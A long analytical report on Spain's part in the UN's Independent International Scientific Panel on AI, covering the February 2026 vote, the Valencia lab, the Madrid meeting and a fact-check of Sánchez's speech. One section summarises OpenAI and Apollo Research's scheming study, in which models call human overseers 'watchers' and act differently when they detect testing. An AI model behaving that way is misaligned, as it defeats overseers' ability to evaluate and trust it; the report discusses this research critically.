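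The Spanish government also hoped to spread its own approach to AI. The ministry said in 2025 that the contribution would move the "Spanish model" of AI to the centre of international negotiations, and La Moncloa wrote in 2026 of building intellectual leadership in areas where Spain has a comparative advantage. This aim is in tension with the role of a UN lab that is supposed to compare national policies impartially. Spain does not control the lab's conclusions, but it provided the money and premises and chose the subject before the staff arrived. The lab's first head is also from Spain, so the lab can still look like a national project.

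By the autumn of 2026 the lab had little to show in public. About 60 people attended the first Valencia Dialogues, four expert workshops held over two days around the launch. UN ODET said two papers would follow in time for the July meeting in Geneva: a white paper for governments on fragmented AI rules, with options for cooperation, and a report on company practice. In late September UN ODET's *News and Resources* page listed the launch announcement but neither paper, though it did include the Panel's report and an ODET study on open AI systems from the same weeks. The lab may have given its papers to delegates in Geneva without publicising them. Even so, an organisation meant to spread knowledge about AI governance should make its written work easier to find and assess.

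### The vote of 12 February 2026

While the lab was still looking for a head, Guterres reduced more than 2,600 applicants to a list of 40. The Assembly usually approves appointments of this kind without a vote. At the same meeting it gave an American and a Mexican seats on the UN's inspection unit in just that way. The United States, however, demanded a recorded vote on the Panel. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result:

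| Position | Number | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In favour | 117 | Including Spain's EU partners, Russia and China |
| Against | 2 | United States, Paraguay |
| Abstaining | 2 | Tunisia, Ukraine |
| Not voting | 72 | The rest of the 193 members |

About three in five governments actively endorsed the Panel, fewer than the "117 to 2" vote suggests. Many delegations miss votes in the Assembly, so the 72 absences do not amount to hidden opposition.

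The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This misdescribes the Panel, which has no power to regulate.

The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process might lead. Shared facts and a regular place to discuss them could, over time, build pressure for common rules in an industry that American companies dominate. The United States could reasonably prefer to stop that process early, even though none of its steps is binding. Its representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", so it might accept a different version, but the UN's account of the meeting includes no American proposal for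 one.

Very few countries sided with the United States in the vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The result was useful to Spain because a text its ambassador had helped to draft had survived, with European support, a direct challenge from the country with the most powerful AI companies.

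Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, because he helps manage a leading state-owned bank. This exposed a drawback of the all-or-nothing list that Chan and Gómez had introduced the previous June. The method stops governments from rejecting individual scientists for political reasons, but it also leaves them no good way to raise a genuine conflict of interest.

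In the debate, Britain urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, weighing evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a core issue. The vote confirmed Orús, the only Spaniard on the list.

### When the UN accepted

After the vote, Spain's representative, also speaking for Costa Rica, repeated Spain's offer to host. Sánchez had offered to host the Panel's first meeting, but the offer now specified the first in-person meeting. The change mattered because the members would first meet online.

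The exact date the UN accepted Spain's offer is hard to establish. UN ODET's timeline has no entry for an agreement with Spain between the election of the co-chairs and the Madrid meeting. On 15 April López said at the ministry's event in Madrid that the Panel would meet in the city the following week, so the UN had accepted by then, probably after 12 February, when Spain was still presenting the offer. An earlier deal is possible, because diplomats sometimes publicly announce an "offer" that officials have already settled privately.

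The UN staff who handle the Panel's logistics presumably arranged the venue with Madrid and the new co-chairs. The UN's account of the February meeting mentions no rival offer. Spain may have been chosen to host the meeting mainly because it was the only country to ask and was willing to contribute.

### A Coruña and military AI

A week before the vote, Spain had hosted a much larger meeting. Delegations from 85 countries came to A Coruña, in north-west Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Military AI is the one part of AI that the Panel may not study. The Netherlands had held the first summit in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea had hosted the second in Seoul in 2024.

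The non-binding A Coruña declaration set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for operators. Governments would also share information on how they oversee military AI, where national security allowed.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed the text. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China, the two countries whose military AI matters most. In Seoul about 60 countries, including the United States, had backed a vaguer "blueprint for action", so Spain got a more specific text but lost much of the support. Some governments disliked the added detail, and some hesitated because relations between Washington and its European allies were tense. A different host would have faced the same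 problems, but the summit does show the limits of Spain's convening power, since Spain could bring 85 governments together but could not persuade most of them to sign.

The United States had also pulled out of a UN conference on development finance that Spain hosted in Seville the previous summer, and the remaining countries adopted the "Seville Commitment" by consensus. Offering a venue for the Panel fits this pattern of Sánchez's government using large UN meetings to show that international cooperation could continue without Washington. The Panel was easier to host than either summit because its 40 scientists did not have to agree on a text with Spain, and no great power could embarrass Spain by refusing to sign one.

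### What other host countries gained

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 give a rough idea of what a host can keep after the delegates go home.

| Host | Text that governments endorsed | What lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A national AI safety institute; an international scientific report on AI safety |
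| South Korea, May 2024, with Britain | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU | Safety commitments from 16 companies; a Korean AI safety institute |
| France, February 2025, with India | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Current AI, a foundation that started with 400 million dollars in commitments |
| India, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration: nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools and practices |
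| Spain, February 2026 (military AI) | A Coruña declaration: 35 countries | The 20 principles |
| Spain, April 2026 (the Panel) | None | The Panel's editorial group |

Britain gained the most. Months before the summit at Bletchley Park, its government had set up the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, so money and technical staff were already in place. The summit gave the institute an international role and helped it get early access to companies' models for testing. The institute continued after the prime minister who founded it left office, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

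Britain's other gain is closer to what Spain was attempting. Governments at Bletchley agreed to support an international report on the science of AI safety, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. He published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, more than a year before he became co-chair of the Panel. The report's secretariat is based in the British institute all year round, whereas Spain hosted the Panel for three days. The UN report has a broader remit and, unlike the British-backed one, a mandate from the General Assembly, but Spain has no comparable role in producing it.

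South Korea shared some of its gains with Britain. In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. The promises were voluntary, but outsiders could hold the companies to them. South Korea also hosted the military summit that September, so within a few months it had done both jobs that Spain would take on in 2026. It opened its own safety institute in November.

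France focused more on investment. Around the time of the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of planned spending on AI in France. Most of the money was private, and some of it would probably have come without a summit. Current AI, a foundation that funds AI projects in the public interest, is easier to credit to the summit. French support helped start it.

India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the next one, which shows that one hosting role can lead to another. It also got both the United States and China to endorse its declaration two weeks after they had refused to endorse Spain's. This comparison somewhat overstates India's success, since its text was broad and civilian, and governments find it much easier to support wider access to AI than to accept limits on their armies.

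Spain's nearest equivalent to an institute is the Valencia lab. Spain paid for the lab in May 2025 and offered to host the Panel in September, so the lab was part of the case for hosting rather than a result of it. The lab is a much weaker asset than Britain's institute because it has a small budget, tests no models, and belongs to the UN.

The Panel's three days of scientific meetings in Madrid were closer to a session of the UN's advisory body on AI than to a summit. That body met in Singapore for two days in May 2024 to work on the recommendations it published that September. Both meetings gave members time together, but a meeting of that kind gives its host no declaration to sponsor and no continuing office to run. Spain could hope for more because it had the lab, but if the two years of funding run from the signing, they end in May 2027, the month the Global Dialogue is due to meet in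 New York.

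## The panel meets in Madrid, April 2026

Óscar López announced on 9 April 2026 that the Madrid meeting would run from 22 to 24 April. He was in A Coruña to launch a think tank for the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), the national AI regulator. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's press release, *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026), covers the Panel only in its last part. The UN must therefore have accepted Spain's offer by 9 April.

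The records of Wednesday's opening include a full speech, photographs and an official account. The rest of the meeting is much harder to reconstruct, and the best evidence for it is Bengio's briefing to the General Assembly eight weeks later.

### The opening in Congress

Francina Armengol, the Speaker of the Congress of Deputies, received the Panel in the Constitutional Room with Sánchez, Albares and López. António Guterres joined by video link. Sánchez spoke late in the ceremony, since he referred back to the experts, to Armengol, to a representative of the University of Santiago de Compostela, and to a video about Spanish programmes that use AI.

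Sánchez said that governing AI needed an alliance of businesses, academics, scientists, legislatures and governments, so it seemed fitting to meet in "the building at the heart of our country's national sovereignty". He called the Constitutional Room one of the most important spaces in Congress. Later in the speech he said that a handful of companies were deciding where AI goes, rather than parliaments and other bodies. Bringing the scientists to a parliament reclaimed some of that power, at least symbolically.

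Congress seems to have done little for the event beyond lending the room. In its account of the morning, La Moncloa names Armengol, a member of Sánchez's party, but no opposition deputy. The captions in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez inaugurates the first meeting of the United Nations Panel* (2026) identify Albares, Sánchez and Armengol, and describe everyone else as "participants". Other deputies may have attended, but there is no sign that they questioned the Panel's members or debated its work.

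La Moncloa quoted only Sánchez and did not name Bengio, Ressa or any other member, which is odd for the opening of a scientific panel. The other speakers' remarks are known mostly from Sánchez's replies. Armengol evidently gave historical examples of technical progress that did harm as well as good, because Sánchez credited her with some before adding steam engines and nuclear power. He also agreed with "María", who had called social networks a "failed State". This was probably Ressa, who has long campaigned against online disinformation, although Spain's secretary of state for AI is also called María. La Moncloa presented the phrase as Sánchez's own.

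La Moncloa recorded that Guterres took part in the Madrid meeting, but not what he said. He had told the members at their online meeting in March, "The world is looking to you for clarity". He also said then that he had met some of them at the AI summit in India in February, so a few may have known each other before Madrid.

### What the members settled

The working sessions appear to have been closed. Bengio called the meeting a "retreat", and neither Spain nor the UN seems to have published minutes or a closing statement. It is unclear whether the members stayed in the Congress building after the ceremony or worked elsewhere in Madrid. The only evidence that they finished on Friday 24 April is the schedule López had announced.

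There is no reliable attendance figure either. Sánchez thanked the members for making the effort to come but did not say how many had. The United Nations (2026) told journalists on 1 July that "over 30" members would be at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, even though the Panel was presenting its own report there. Some of the 40 members may likewise not have travelled to Madrid.

Members arrived with their own priorities. Shortly before the meeting, Lennon and Mohamed (2026) interviewed Menna El-Assady for *Putting humans at the centre*. El-Assady, a Panel member at ETH Zurich, studies how people and AI systems can work together. She wanted public digital infrastructure for anyone who wished to develop AI, models that reflect more languages and cultures, and watermarks that show whether a person or a machine made something. The Panel's 40 members had to agree by July on which subjects mattered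 most.

According to Bengio's June briefing, reproduced by UN Transcripts, the editorial group that came out of the Madrid meeting included at least one volunteer from each of the seven working groups and met every week. It took urgent decisions, kept the working groups in touch with each other and watched for tasks that nobody had picked up. Any member of the Panel could attend, which matters because a small group that makes quick decisions about wording can have a lot of influence over a text that 40 people will sign.

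The members also discussed the report's structure in Madrid. The version Bengio described in June has four parts. The first defines AI and argues for an independent assessment of it. The second reviews the evidence on broad subjects such as advancing capabilities and the concentration of power, and the third gives findings and examples for particular fields. The fourth covers gaps in the evidence, the limits of the mandate and the Panel's next steps. Bengio said all the members had helped develop this structure, but he did not say they adopted it in Madrid, and they may have finished it online.

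The working groups were probably older than the Madrid meeting. The editorial group drew its volunteers from them, so they must have existed by the time it formed. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Their themes were:

- advances in AI science
- uses of AI in science, health, education and agriculture
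- economic effects
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The same seven headings organise the findings that the UN announced on 1 July, so in choosing its groups the Panel also chose much of the report's outline. But the headings are broad enough to fit all three of El-Assady's proposals, and when the members left Madrid they still had to make the harder decisions about what to include.

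The Panel had little freedom over its timetable because it had to present its findings at the Global Dialogue in early July. Lennon and Mohamed expected the report to come out at the Dialogue, but the Panel published it five days earlier, 68 days after the last scheduled day in Madrid, which gave delegates some time to read it first. Bengio said it had been clear from the beginning that nobody could write a comprehensive report in the time available. The members therefore settled on a preliminary assessment and left the first full annual report for 2027. Bengio did not say when they decided this.

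The Panel already met weekly by video, but Bengio said that the editorial group came out of "organic discussions", which happen more easily over three days in one place than in a scheduled call. Ressa did not mention Madrid at the same briefing, but she said that most members had not really known each other and had never worked together, and she admitted to "moments of hair-tearing frustration". In her view, differences between nations were not the hardest part, because members from rival countries agreed on most of the evidence. A group like that has a practical need to meet in person, and meeting before the first draft was probably more useful than meeting after it.

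### The dinner at IE Tower

Members also went to a working dinner at IE Tower, the high-rise campus of IE University in the north of Madrid. The rector, Manuel Muñiz, welcomed them, and faculty then asked them about assessing the risks of AI, public trust, innovation and the long-term effects on society. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, thanked the university for hosting the discussion. The dinner may have taken place on 24 April, the last day of the meeting, but the university gave no date in either of its two published accounts.

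The dinner was a private event. IE University described it as "on the margins" of the Panel's meeting and, in a second account, called itself the promoter. It did not credit the government with organising or paying for the dinner in either account. The university does have a link to Sánchez's government through Muñiz, who was a secretary of state in the Foreign Ministry in 2020 and 2021, responsible for Spain's image abroad. That link may have helped with the invitation, but the dinner was not part of the official programme. The academic who spoke in Congress came from Santiago de Compostela, a public university.

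IE University first described the dinner as an example of universities serving as "neutral platforms" between science, technology and public policy. In its second account, it called universities a "link", which is easier to defend. A university can be neutral by taking no side and letting people with different interests talk. IE's dinner only partly met that standard, because the university chose the guests and its own staff asked the questions. IE published none of the questions or answers, so outsiders can't judge how critical the exchange was.

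Universities also have interests in AI. They compete for research money, and IE, which began as a business school, sells courses to the managers and companies adopting the technology. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel felt the pull of "a heavily industry-funded field", and much of that field is in universities. Muñiz said that the aim should be open, inclusive and prosperous societies, which is a political goal, though one many people would support. The host also gained publicity from the evening, so calling it "neutral" was generous. None of this makes the dinner improper, since the members took no decisions there and talking to academics is a normal part of their job.

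### Where "architect" came from

In Madrid, Sánchez used the word "architecture" in two senses. He first called the Panel and the Global Dialogue the most ambitious architecture yet created for governing AI, and gave the credit to the General Assembly. He then said that societies and governments did not want to be "mere observers of this technology" but wanted a part in designing "its architecture". This second remark expressed a wish about the future, and grammatically it concerned the technology more than the UN bodies. La Moncloa shortened it to a heading about "designing the AI architecture". People sometimes call Spain an "architect" of global AI governance, a word Sánchez did not use in Madrid, and they are most likely shortening his remark further.

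López's ministry did not use the label in its notices about the Panel that spring either. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *La española Ana García Robles dirigirá el Laboratorio de Gobernanza* (2026) describes a "global architecture" as an aim of the UN, not as something Spain had built. Officials preferred to talk about leadership, and over time they became less careful about sharing the credit.

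| Date in 2026 | Who | Description of Spain's role | Mentions Costa Rica? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 February | Digital ministry | Strengthens its "leadership"; co-facilitated the talks | Yes |
| 9 April | López and his ministry | "Pioneers" and "vanguard"; co-facilitator | Yes |
| 15 April | Digital ministry | "Has led" the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue | No |
| 21 April | María González Veracruz, secretary of state for AI | "Leading the global debate"; "key" to creating the Panel | No |
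| 22 April | Sánchez | Wants to help design the architecture | No |
| 28 May | Digital ministry | "Has led" recent UN initiatives | No |

In February the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) listed Costa Rica before Spain when naming the two co-facilitators. *Óscar López anima a “actuar ahora”* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026), issued later for the launch of the Valencia lab, gave Spain's leadership at the UN as one reason for putting the lab there. In September López went a little further, citing the formation of the Panel as an example of Spanish government policy alongside AESIA and Spain's charter of digital rights (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). Unlike AESIA, which a Spanish government created, the Panel was negotiated by 193 countries.

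"Co-facilitator" is the accurate word for Spain's role. "Architect" would suggest that Spain designed the Panel, but the two ambassadors' early designs for choosing its members all failed. Surprisingly, Sánchez did not mention the negotiations in his speech. Spain's half of the drafting was his best evidence that Spain had helped design anything, but he spoke instead about the EU AI Act, the Valencia lab and hosting the Panel.

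### Press coverage and the opposition

Sánchez told the Panel that it was "a shame" their meeting would probably not lead the news that day or the next. He seems to have been right. The accounts that are easy to find come from the Spanish government, the UN and IE University, which all had a stake in the event. Even the UN, Spain's partner, gave the host little publicity. Lennon and Mohamed's preview for the UN's own news service described the coming "in-person summit" without mentioning Madrid or Spain.

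The format explains much of this. The sessions after the opening were closed, the meeting ended without a declaration, and there would be no findings until July. The government had also done little to build interest. López announced the dates at an event about something else, and on 15 April he mentioned the meeting again as one item in a long list of Spain's achievements in AI. Prime Minister Sánchez's speech about American technology companies was the most newsworthy part of the three days, but he had been making similar criticisms of them for months.

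Spain's opposition parties, chiefly the conservative People's Party (PP) and the far-right Vox, do not appear to have reacted in public. The government was not asking Congress to vote on anything and does not seem to have published what the meeting cost. The two parties therefore had little to oppose, and their silence does not imply support.

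## Sánchez's case for Spain's role, tested

In his speech to the Panel on 22 April, Sánchez tried to explain why a country like Spain should help decide how the world governs AI. He had made part of the argument in India two months earlier. According to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez* (2026), he warned there against leaving power over AI "in the hands of a few". In Madrid Sánchez added statistics, a comparison with nuclear weapons and a story about AI models that notice when people are watching them. He moved back and forth between his points, but put in order they make five steps:

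1. A handful of companies, all from the United States, decide where AI goes. Parliaments and elected governments do not, and neither does the market.
2. This is a concentration of power and not only of capacity, because "technology is power". He called the result an "oligarchy" and a "silent colonialism" that reaches Europe too.
3. Markets will not correct it. Technology brings social progress only when societies and governments steer it, and even the makers of the most powerful models do not believe that market forces alone can govern them.
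4. AI therefore needs common rules, and the UN should host the debate about them because all nations can meet there "on an equal footing".
5. Spain should help to design those rules. Its ambition is "not to participate in the artificial intelligence race" but to contribute to responsible AI that benefits everyone.

Sánchez was more cautious about the fourth step than his language about oligarchs suggests. He said that national and European laws matter, that he hoped for multilateral ones too, and that regulation would struggle without businesses' support. Regulation would therefore need help from the companies he had accused earlier in the speech of serving only their own interests. Governments often need help from the industries they regulate, but he did not explain why these companies would give it.

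### The figures and their sources

Sánchez named no sources, but most of his numbers closely match figures in two publications. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) is a note for the US Federal Reserve, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) is Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics.

| Sánchez's figure | Published figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
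| The US has 74% of AI computing capacity | 74% | Haag |
| The EU has "just 5%" | 4.8% | Haag |
| US private investment in AI was 286 billion dollars in 2025 | 285.88 billion | Stanford HAI |
| That was 14 times Europe's | 13.7 times (Europe: 20.92 billion) | Stanford HAI |
| That was 23 times China's | 23.0 times (China: 12.41 billion) | Stanford HAI |

The computing shares are less reliable than they sounded. They come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large computing clusters, and cover only the AI supercomputers that researchers could observe, which Haag puts at 10 to 20% of the world's total capacity. The data stop in July 2025, nine months before the speech. Haag warns that the Chinese numbers are unreliable because China hides much of its capacity and the count misses smuggled chips. The shares could be off by a good deal, but even a large error wouldn't close the gap between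 74% and 5%.

Europe looks stronger by number of data centres. Haag counts about 2,250 in the EU and 4,049 in the United States. But Sánchez's measure is more relevant, because most ordinary data centres can't train a leading AI model.

Hosting computers is also different from controlling them. Sánchez said that the United States is "home to" 74% of the capacity. His office's summary of the speech, La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), went further and said that the country "controls" it. Private companies own most of the large American clusters, though the US government can regulate those companies. Sánchez was complaining about the companies, so "home to" fitted his argument better than "controls".

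The investment figure is accurate for what Stanford HAI measured, which is private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than 1.5 million dollars. It excludes what the largest technology companies spend on data centres from their own revenue, as well as Chinese state funds, which had put an estimated 184 billion dollars into AI companies by 2023. The comparison with China is therefore the weakest of the three investment figures. Sánchez did say that he was describing the American private sector, but many listeners will have heard a comparison between the two countries' total efforts.

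The claim that five companies hold almost 60% of the generative AI market is the hardest to check. *Generative AI Market Size* (2026), from the market research firm Global Market Insights, lists the top five in 2025 as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, all of them American. It puts OpenAI's share at a little over 23.6%, so the other four would need about 36% between them to reach 60%, which is plausible. But this edition came out in September 2026, so Sánchez's speechwriters must have used an earlier one or a different source. The list also mixes companies that build models with one that mainly makes chips, so a share of this market is only a rough guide to who decides how AI develops.

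Sánchez then asked how much of the 286 billion dollars was spent on protecting people from AI's dangers, and said he was sure the amount was "minuscule". He may be right, but he gave no figure.

### Is 286 billion dollars 17% of Spain's GDP?

Sánchez said that American investment equalled 17% of Spain's gross domestic product (GDP). Checking this requires converting Spain's GDP from euros to dollars. *Quarterly National Spanish Accounts* (2026), from Spain's statistics office, INE, gives a GDP of 1,687.2 billion euros for 2025. The Bank of Finland's *Average annual exchange rates for the year 2025* gives an average rate of 1.13 dollars to the euro.

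- GDP in dollars: 1,687.2 billion × 1.13 = 1,906.5 billion
- American investment as a share of it: 286 ÷ 1,906.5 = 0.150, or 15%

The correct figure is 15%. The 17% could come from dividing dollars by euros without converting (286 ÷ 1,687.2 = 0.170), or from using the previous year's GDP. INE reports that the economy grew by 5.8% in current prices in 2025, so GDP in 2024 was about 1,595 billion euros. That is 1,722 billion dollars at 2024's average rate of roughly 1.08 dollars to the euro, and 286 billion is 16.6% of it. The second mistake seems at least as likely, since INE published its full accounts for 2025 less than four weeks before the speech and many international tables would still have shown 2024. Either way, the error is small and the argument doesn't depend on it.

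Private AI investment would have been a more telling comparison. Spain is not in the top 15 of Stanford HAI's ranking, where Sweden is fifteenth with $0.97 billion, so American companies raised at least 290 times as much as Spanish ones. Spain ranks fifteenth for the number of newly funded AI companies, with 33, against 1,953 in the United States. This gap helps explain why Sánchez would rather write rules for AI than compete to develop it.

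### Does one country steer AI?

A country can lead in both money and computers without deciding what everyone else uses. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), published three days before the Madrid speech, reported that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. In May 2023, the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test.

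Chinese companies have also gained many users by letting anyone download their models. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use on OpenRouter at the end of 2024 to 30% over the course of 2025. The Atlantic Council calls this a share of "global AI use", which is too strong because most people use AI through apps such as ChatGPT that do not go through OpenRouter. Even so, a Spanish company that dislikes an American supplier's terms can now run a good Chinese model on its own machines.

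Sánchez's Madrid speech in April mentions China only as a country that America outspent. In New York the previous September, he had said that such a powerful technology must not be shut away in private interests "or in authoritarian regimes", but the Madrid speech left out the warning about authoritarian regimes. Including China would have complicated the first step of his argument without ruining it. Depending on two foreign countries is better than depending on one, but Spain would still be relying on models it does not design.

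The third step has better support than the unnamed model-makers Sánchez relied on. In a study for the journal Economic Policy, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found that the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated because training them takes so much computing power and data. They also expected AI companies to have growing reasons to combine with chip makers and sellers of consumer products, according to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*. Newcomers would find it much harder to challenge a company that owns the chips, the model and the app.

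But they are concerned with what happens without clear antitrust rules, and the UN does not handle antitrust. National authorities and the European Commission can block a merger or fine a company that abuses its position, whereas the General Assembly can only make recommendations. Sánchez's third step therefore supports acting through the EU at least as well as it supports acting through the UN. The UN matters more to countries that have no such authority, or whose markets are too small for a large American company to fear losing. This makes the fourth step a stronger argument for Costa Rica than for Spain, which already has a say in EU law.

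### The nuclear comparison

Sánchez has several times cited nuclear technology as an example of something dangerous that governments can control. In September 2025 he recalled that the UN promoted the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to put nuclear energy to peaceful use. He said that no country has used nuclear weapons against another since then.

Both statements are true, but he implied that the first explains the second. No country used nuclear weapons between August 1945 and the agency's founding in 1957 either. Its inspectors mainly check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and they have no authority over the arsenals of the United States or Russia. He also mentioned advances in radiotherapy and proton therapy, which he sensibly credited to the technology and not the agency. Doctors in California first treated a patient with protons in 1954, three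 years before the agency was founded.

Sánchez (2026) gave a more convincing history at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. In *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain, Pedro Sánchez*, he credited arms treaties with dramatically cutting nuclear arsenals, and called nuclear deterrence "a gamble" because technical or human errors had nearly started a war several times. He reminded the audience that nuclear bombs had fallen on Spain by accident in 1966. If the world avoided nuclear war partly by luck, as this account implies, the atomic agency deserves less credit than he gave it in New York.

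In Madrid, Sánchez said that governments and scientists had limited the use of nuclear power, but "that nuclear non-proliferation treaty has now expired". This is wrong, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has no end date. Its members opened their eleventh review conference in New York six days after he spoke.

The translation made the mistake look a little worse. In the Spanish transcript, *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración de la primera reunión*, Sánchez (2026) says that the treaty "se ha superado", which is closer to "events have overtaken it". He almost certainly meant New START, the agreement that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that it expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on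 deploying those weapons. Nine days later in Munich, Sánchez asked the nuclear powers to sign "a new START Treaty" to follow the expired one. He also called there for a "moral" rearmament, a phrase he used again in Madrid, so he or his speechwriters were probably adapting the Munich text.

The confusion matters because neither treaty supports the fourth step. Two rivals negotiated New START outside the UN, and it lasted only as long as both wanted it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes nearly every country but does not treat them as equals, since it accepts five states as nuclear powers and forbids the rest to acquire nuclear weapons. A similar deal on AI would let the United States and China keep their most powerful systems while Spain promised not to build comparable ones.

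The review conference in New York also showed how easily a few governments can block an agreement. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. This time the delegates could not agree on wording that faulted Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* recounts that Russia blocked the document in 2022 and the United States did so in 2015. The treaty still works without these documents, but it already had binding duties and inspectors, which rules on AI would lack at the start.

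A closer parallel than the one Sánchez chose is the scientific committee that the General Assembly set up in 1955 to assess the effects of atomic radiation. Like the Panel, it had no power over governments. Its findings on fallout gave them a shared set of facts and helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Panel could achieve roughly that much at best, and the treaty depended on the nuclear powers deciding to act.

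### The "watchers" study

Near the end of the speech, Sánchez described research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He said it had found "something disturbing": advanced models call the humans who monitor them "watchers" in their internal reasoning, and behave differently when they know someone is observing them.

The two organisations published the study in September 2025. They placed leading models in artificial situations to look for early signs of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers could compare what a model did with what it had written beforehand. They also tried a training method to reduce scheming. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the training can reduce scheming significantly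 but does not eliminate it, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests makes the findings harder to interpret.

Suppose a model could cheat on a task and does not. It may have learned to be honest, or it may have detected the test and behaved as the testers wanted. The score is the same either way, but only a model that has learned to be honest can be trusted outside the laboratory. A lower rate of bad behaviour after training could therefore overstate how much safer the model has become.

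Sánchez summarised the study's main facts fairly. The Decoder, an AI news site, confirms that in their reasoning the models often used "watchers" to mean human overseers, one of several odd terms they used in their own way. He was also right that models' awareness of a test can affect their behaviour, one of the most important problems the study raised.

Sánchez did not mention that the researchers had built the situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often models scheme in ordinary use. He also left out that the training reduced this behaviour. As a result, his conclusion that the most powerful AI in history "decides for itself when to follow the rules" sounds like a description of everyday AI use, although it came from stress tests.

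He then turned the word into a slogan, promising that "we are not going to be 'watchers'" but "leading actors". This reversed the lesson of the study, in which the watchers are the people who supervise the models, and supervision is becoming harder. A better response would be to watch more closely and with better tools. It was also an odd thing to tell the Panel's members, whose role is to watch and who may not prescribe action.

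### What a country outside the race can do

The obvious weakness of the UN route is that it is slow. The Panel met in Madrid 19 months after the Global Digital Compact and still had no findings. In 2025, private AI investment in the United States grew by 160%, according to Stanford HAI. The UN also cannot bind the countries that lead in AI, and in February the United States had voted against the Panel's membership.

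Sánchez answered that the Panel could go "where regulation cannot". He did not explain this, but shared evidence can be useful before anyone is ready to write a law. Governments that already accept the same account of the risks will find it easier to agree later on rules for testing AI models. His argument is stronger for slow-moving problems, such as unequal access to computing power, than for fast-moving ones, because a yearly report will often describe models that companies have already replaced.

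The second objection is that a country outside the AI race has little to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about 670 billion dollars on computing clusters in a single year. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of Spain's 3 million euros for the Valencia lab in under three minutes. Spain's contribution to the UN does not oblige those companies to take its view into account.

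The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more encouraging, up to a point. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no plans for any, first proposed the idea at the UN in 1958. Three years later the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. But the United States and the Soviet Union then controlled the drafting, and the treaty moved forward only after they had presented identical texts in 1967. Spain did not join until 1987. A small or middle-sized country can put an idea on the agenda and give it a respectable form while the great powers are still undecided, but it can't make them accept the result.

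Spain's EU membership gives it more leverage than Ireland had in 1958. A company that wants to sell an AI system in the EU must follow the AI Act wherever its headquarters are, and Spain has a vote when the member states write or amend such laws. Sánchez mentioned the AI Act in Madrid as an example of shared European values, though he could have presented it as a source of power.

Countries can also gain influence by offering AI developers something they lack. According to the Carnegie Endowment, grid constraints, permitting and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States, while Gulf states are using energy and capital to attract developers. Spain could also offer sites and electricity, and attach conditions on safety or public access. But it would then be joining the race, at least as a supplier, which is hard to reconcile with Sánchez's fifth step. A country can,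 to some extent, both race and write rules. Britain's AI Security Institute has influence over safety testing because its staff know how to test the models, and Spain's government funds AI programmes at home.

The last objection is that strict rules drive investment away. The United States used a version of it against the Panel. Sánchez replied that the AI Act was not meant to hold back innovation and that doing so would be impossible anyway. His reply does not settle the objection, because a law can lead a company to do its work elsewhere even if no law can stop innovation worldwide.

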